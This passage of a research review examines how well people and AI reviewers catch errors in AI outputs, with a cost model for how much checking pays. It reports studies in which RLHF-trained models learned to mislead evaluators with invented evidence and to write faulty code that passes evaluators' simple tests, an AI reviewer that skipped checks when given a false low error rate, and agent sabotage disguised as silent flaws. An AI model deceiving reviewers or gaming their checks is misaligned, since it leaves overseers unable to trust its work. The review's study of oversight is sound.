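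Suppose a review queue contains 60 harmful outputs and the assistant misclassifies 20 of them as harmless. If the rates for candidate answers applied, reviewers would find about 38 of the 60 with or without the assistant's help. But they would find about four of the 20 misclassified outputs with help, compared with about seven without it. A developer who counted only the total would miss this drop.

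Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the difference. Still, the details suggest that people deferred to the model. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another was right, people who picked a listed answer seldom picked the right one (11% of the time on the deceptive answers), even though the display did not show which candidate the model preferred. The split questions left people little to do; on one dataset, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts.

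People's independent judgements were still valuable because their errors overlapped less with a model's errors than the two models' errors overlapped with each other. Always choosing the correct answer when either source had it would give 78–79% accuracy with a person and a model, compared with 75% with two models. Actual methods of choosing between the two answers fell well short of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of models, confidence measures and forms of help, and the results averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

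How well people check AI outputs may depend more on what an AI assistant shows them than on whether they have one. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2024 for *amplified oversight*, the use of AI to help people judge AI. In the fact-checking experiments reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people relied too much on an assistant that showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. They did better when it showed only the evidence it had found. A review tool could show the relevant log entries but withhold the salience score until the reviewer has answered, much as the mammogram experiments delayed the marks.

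### Highlights and silent faults

Highlighting in AI text can speed up checking without making it more reliable. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that connect an AI's answer to the supporting facts in the question. With highlights, people took 47 seconds per answer on average, about 15 seconds less than without them. They recognised 84% of the correct answers but only 55% of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 1.1. The highlights tended to make people believe an answer was right, perhaps because a visible link to a fact looks like proof.

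Highlighting doubtful passages instead can miss a false claim that a language model repeats every time it is asked. The method in *SpanUQ* (2026) marks the parts of an answer that the model seems unsure of, so it finds very little uncertainty in such a claim and leaves it unmarked. *SpanUQ* warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text. It offers no evidence from readers, but the experiments with unmarked cancers make the warning credible.

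Marking contradictions may work better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests that software could find and highlight them. Highlighting would not help with a false account that is consistent throughout.

Agents are harder to check because the reviewer has to judge a series of actions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

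In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was correct, visibly failing or silently flawed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same experiment. Participants were confident even as they missed the silent flaws, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular fault. Someone might run the program once and see no error, without trying the unusual input that breaks it. Sabotage by an agent would probably look more like a silent flaw than a crash, so a reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that a transcript is safe.

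AI agents have helped people with a related task, making generative AI misbehave. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), the agents raised the average success rate of 71 auditors' attacks from 4.0% to 14.2% and broadened the range of attacks each auditor tried. But auditors often accepted the agents' assessments and draft reports with little change. Together with the fact-checking results, this suggests that machines are more helpful for guiding people's searches than for supplying conclusions. Reviewers who search existing transcripts may benefit less than these auditors, who were provoking new failures.

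### How much checking a rare error justifies

Checking less when errors are rare is sometimes the sensible choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when. Let *q* be the chance that an output contains an error and κ the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is there. Repairing an error costs *R* minutes, and missing it costs *c*. If the search is equally likely to succeed in any given minute, someone who checks for *V* minutes finds the error with probability

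hit rate = 1 − e^(−*V*/κ).

The checker should stop when one more minute of checking saves less than a minute of later trouble. An extra minute finds an error with a chance of about (*q*/κ) × e^(−*V*/κ), and each find saves *c* − *R*. Setting the product equal to 1 gives

best checking time = κ × ln(*q* ÷ *q*†), where *q*† = κ ÷ (*c* − *R*).

If *q* is below *q*†, checking isn't worth the time. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600 minutes, so *q*† is about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to several error rates.

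| Share of outputs with an error | Best checking time per output | Hit rate | Errors missed per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.01% | none | 0% | 1 |

As errors become rarer, the hit rate falls, as it does in the laboratory, but here the fall isn't the result of anyone's mistake. The checker spends less time checking and still misses the same number of errors, until checking is no longer worthwhile.

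Ranking can also change whether a search is worth the reviewer's time. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, spending an average of five minutes searching each output is worthwhile only if missing a harm is worse than losing about 830 hours. In a ranked queue where 3% of outputs are harmful, that threshold is just under three hours. Serious harms may be far worse than either loss, but they usually fall on someone other than the reviewer, so reviewers who set their own pace may check too little.

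Reviewers also need to know how common harm is in their queue. If they think only 1% of outputs are harmful in the queue where 3% are, the formula gives a checking time of 0.8 minutes instead of 6.3, and they miss three times as many harmful outputs. The exact figures depend on the assumed search curve, but Lijo shows that under any curve, underestimating the error rate never makes the calculated best checking time longer.

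Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, not on people. It reviewed short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up any figure. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as three minutes lost and a missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

When the instructions stated an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four briefs. At 5% it checked everything in 54% of them, and at 10% or more it always checked everything. It almost never checked just some of the figures, although the model predicts a gradual change. The test can't show how many errors the reviewer would miss at 2%, because none of the briefs in that condition contained any errors.

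The clearer result came from briefs with a true error rate of 30%. The reviewer caught all 12 errors in 40 briefs when it was told the correct rate, but missed nine of them when it was told the rate was 3%. Adding an instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified reduced the misses only to seven. In 26 of the 40 briefs with this instruction, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. It corrected the error every time it looked at a line that exposed it, so it missed errors only when it didn't look at those lines.

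This is a warning to developers who use AI reviewers as the last check on a queue, because a misleading statement about how safe the outputs are could make those reviewers skip most of the work. It is weak evidence about how people would behave, because the AI reviewer was given explicit costs and mostly did the arithmetic, whereas human reviewers seldom know either the cost of a miss or the error rate.

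### Errors that survive because reviewers miss them

So far, this analysis has treated the difficulty of spotting an error as fixed, but training may change it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI argue that when AI agents research how to make future AI systems safe, their work could contain serious errors that reviewers miss, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

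Part of the argument is that a model trained on human approval learns to avoid the errors reviewers notice. Training doesn't correct the errors they overlook, and may even reward them. The remaining errors are therefore concentrated among those people are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file in a way that reveals to an AI system that it is being tested for hidden goals.

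Training away the errors that reviewers catch does not by itself increase the number they miss. Suppose a set of outputs contains 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. If training removed exactly the errors they caught, 10 obvious and 80 subtle ones would remain. The reviewers' overall hit rate would fall from 55% to 28%, as Bowkis and colleagues' argument implies, but the number of errors they missed would also fall, from 90 to 65. That number could rise only if training created new subtle errors or if reviewers became less careful because they saw fewer errors.

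There is some evidence that training leads models to produce wrong answers that look right to people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer to a question about a long passage, while ten students had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. RLHF barely improved correctness, but people approved more of the outputs after it.

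On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people wrongly approved 41% of the earlier answers and 65% of the later ones. With a more general reward, the figures were 47% and 70%. For programs, wrong approvals rose by 18 percentage points. Because the comparison used the same questions, the increase can't be explained by training removing the easy errors and leaving the hard ones. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

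The programming result follows closely from the reward, which the model earned by passing the two simplest tests of each program. The evaluators wrote 2.4 simple tests on average, so the model was optimising for something very similar to the evaluators' own checks. Both models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more. The study shows that the effect can happen under ordinary training methods, but not how large it is in current systems. Bowkis and colleagues say that many errors in current research outputs are relatively easy to catch.

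Bowkis and colleagues also assume that the people who review the final work miss the same subtle errors as the people whose ratings trained the model, and that nothing else exposes those errors. AI critics could make the first assumption less accurate, since OpenAI's critic found errors in work that people had called flawless. But if developers then trained the model on the critic's verdicts, the remaining errors would be ones that the critic also tends to miss. The second assumption is often false in ordinary use, where faulty code crashes and customers complain. Bowkis and colleagues think it holds for research on whether an advanced AI system is safe, because discovering an error by deploying the system could be catastrophic.

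To test the claim that training concentrates errors in reviewers' blind spots, researchers need natural errors and a reliable way to identify them that the reviewers don't have. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, and research questions whose answers became known after the model's training. Researchers could give non-experts outputs from before and after training, without saying which were which. If the non-experts caught the same share of errors in both, the claim would be wrong for that task. If they caught a smaller share after training, the claim would be right, but training would still have made the outputs safer if they missed fewer errors per 1,000 outputs.

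Planted errors are a poor substitute in this test because they have not gone through the same selection. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at recognising a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but no better than chance at recognising misleading answers that arose from ordinary training.

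The same selection could affect a ranker. If a developer trains a model to avoid outputs that the ranker flags, the number of flags will fall whether the model has become less harmful or its harmful outputs just score lower. Queue recall measured before that training would then be out of date.
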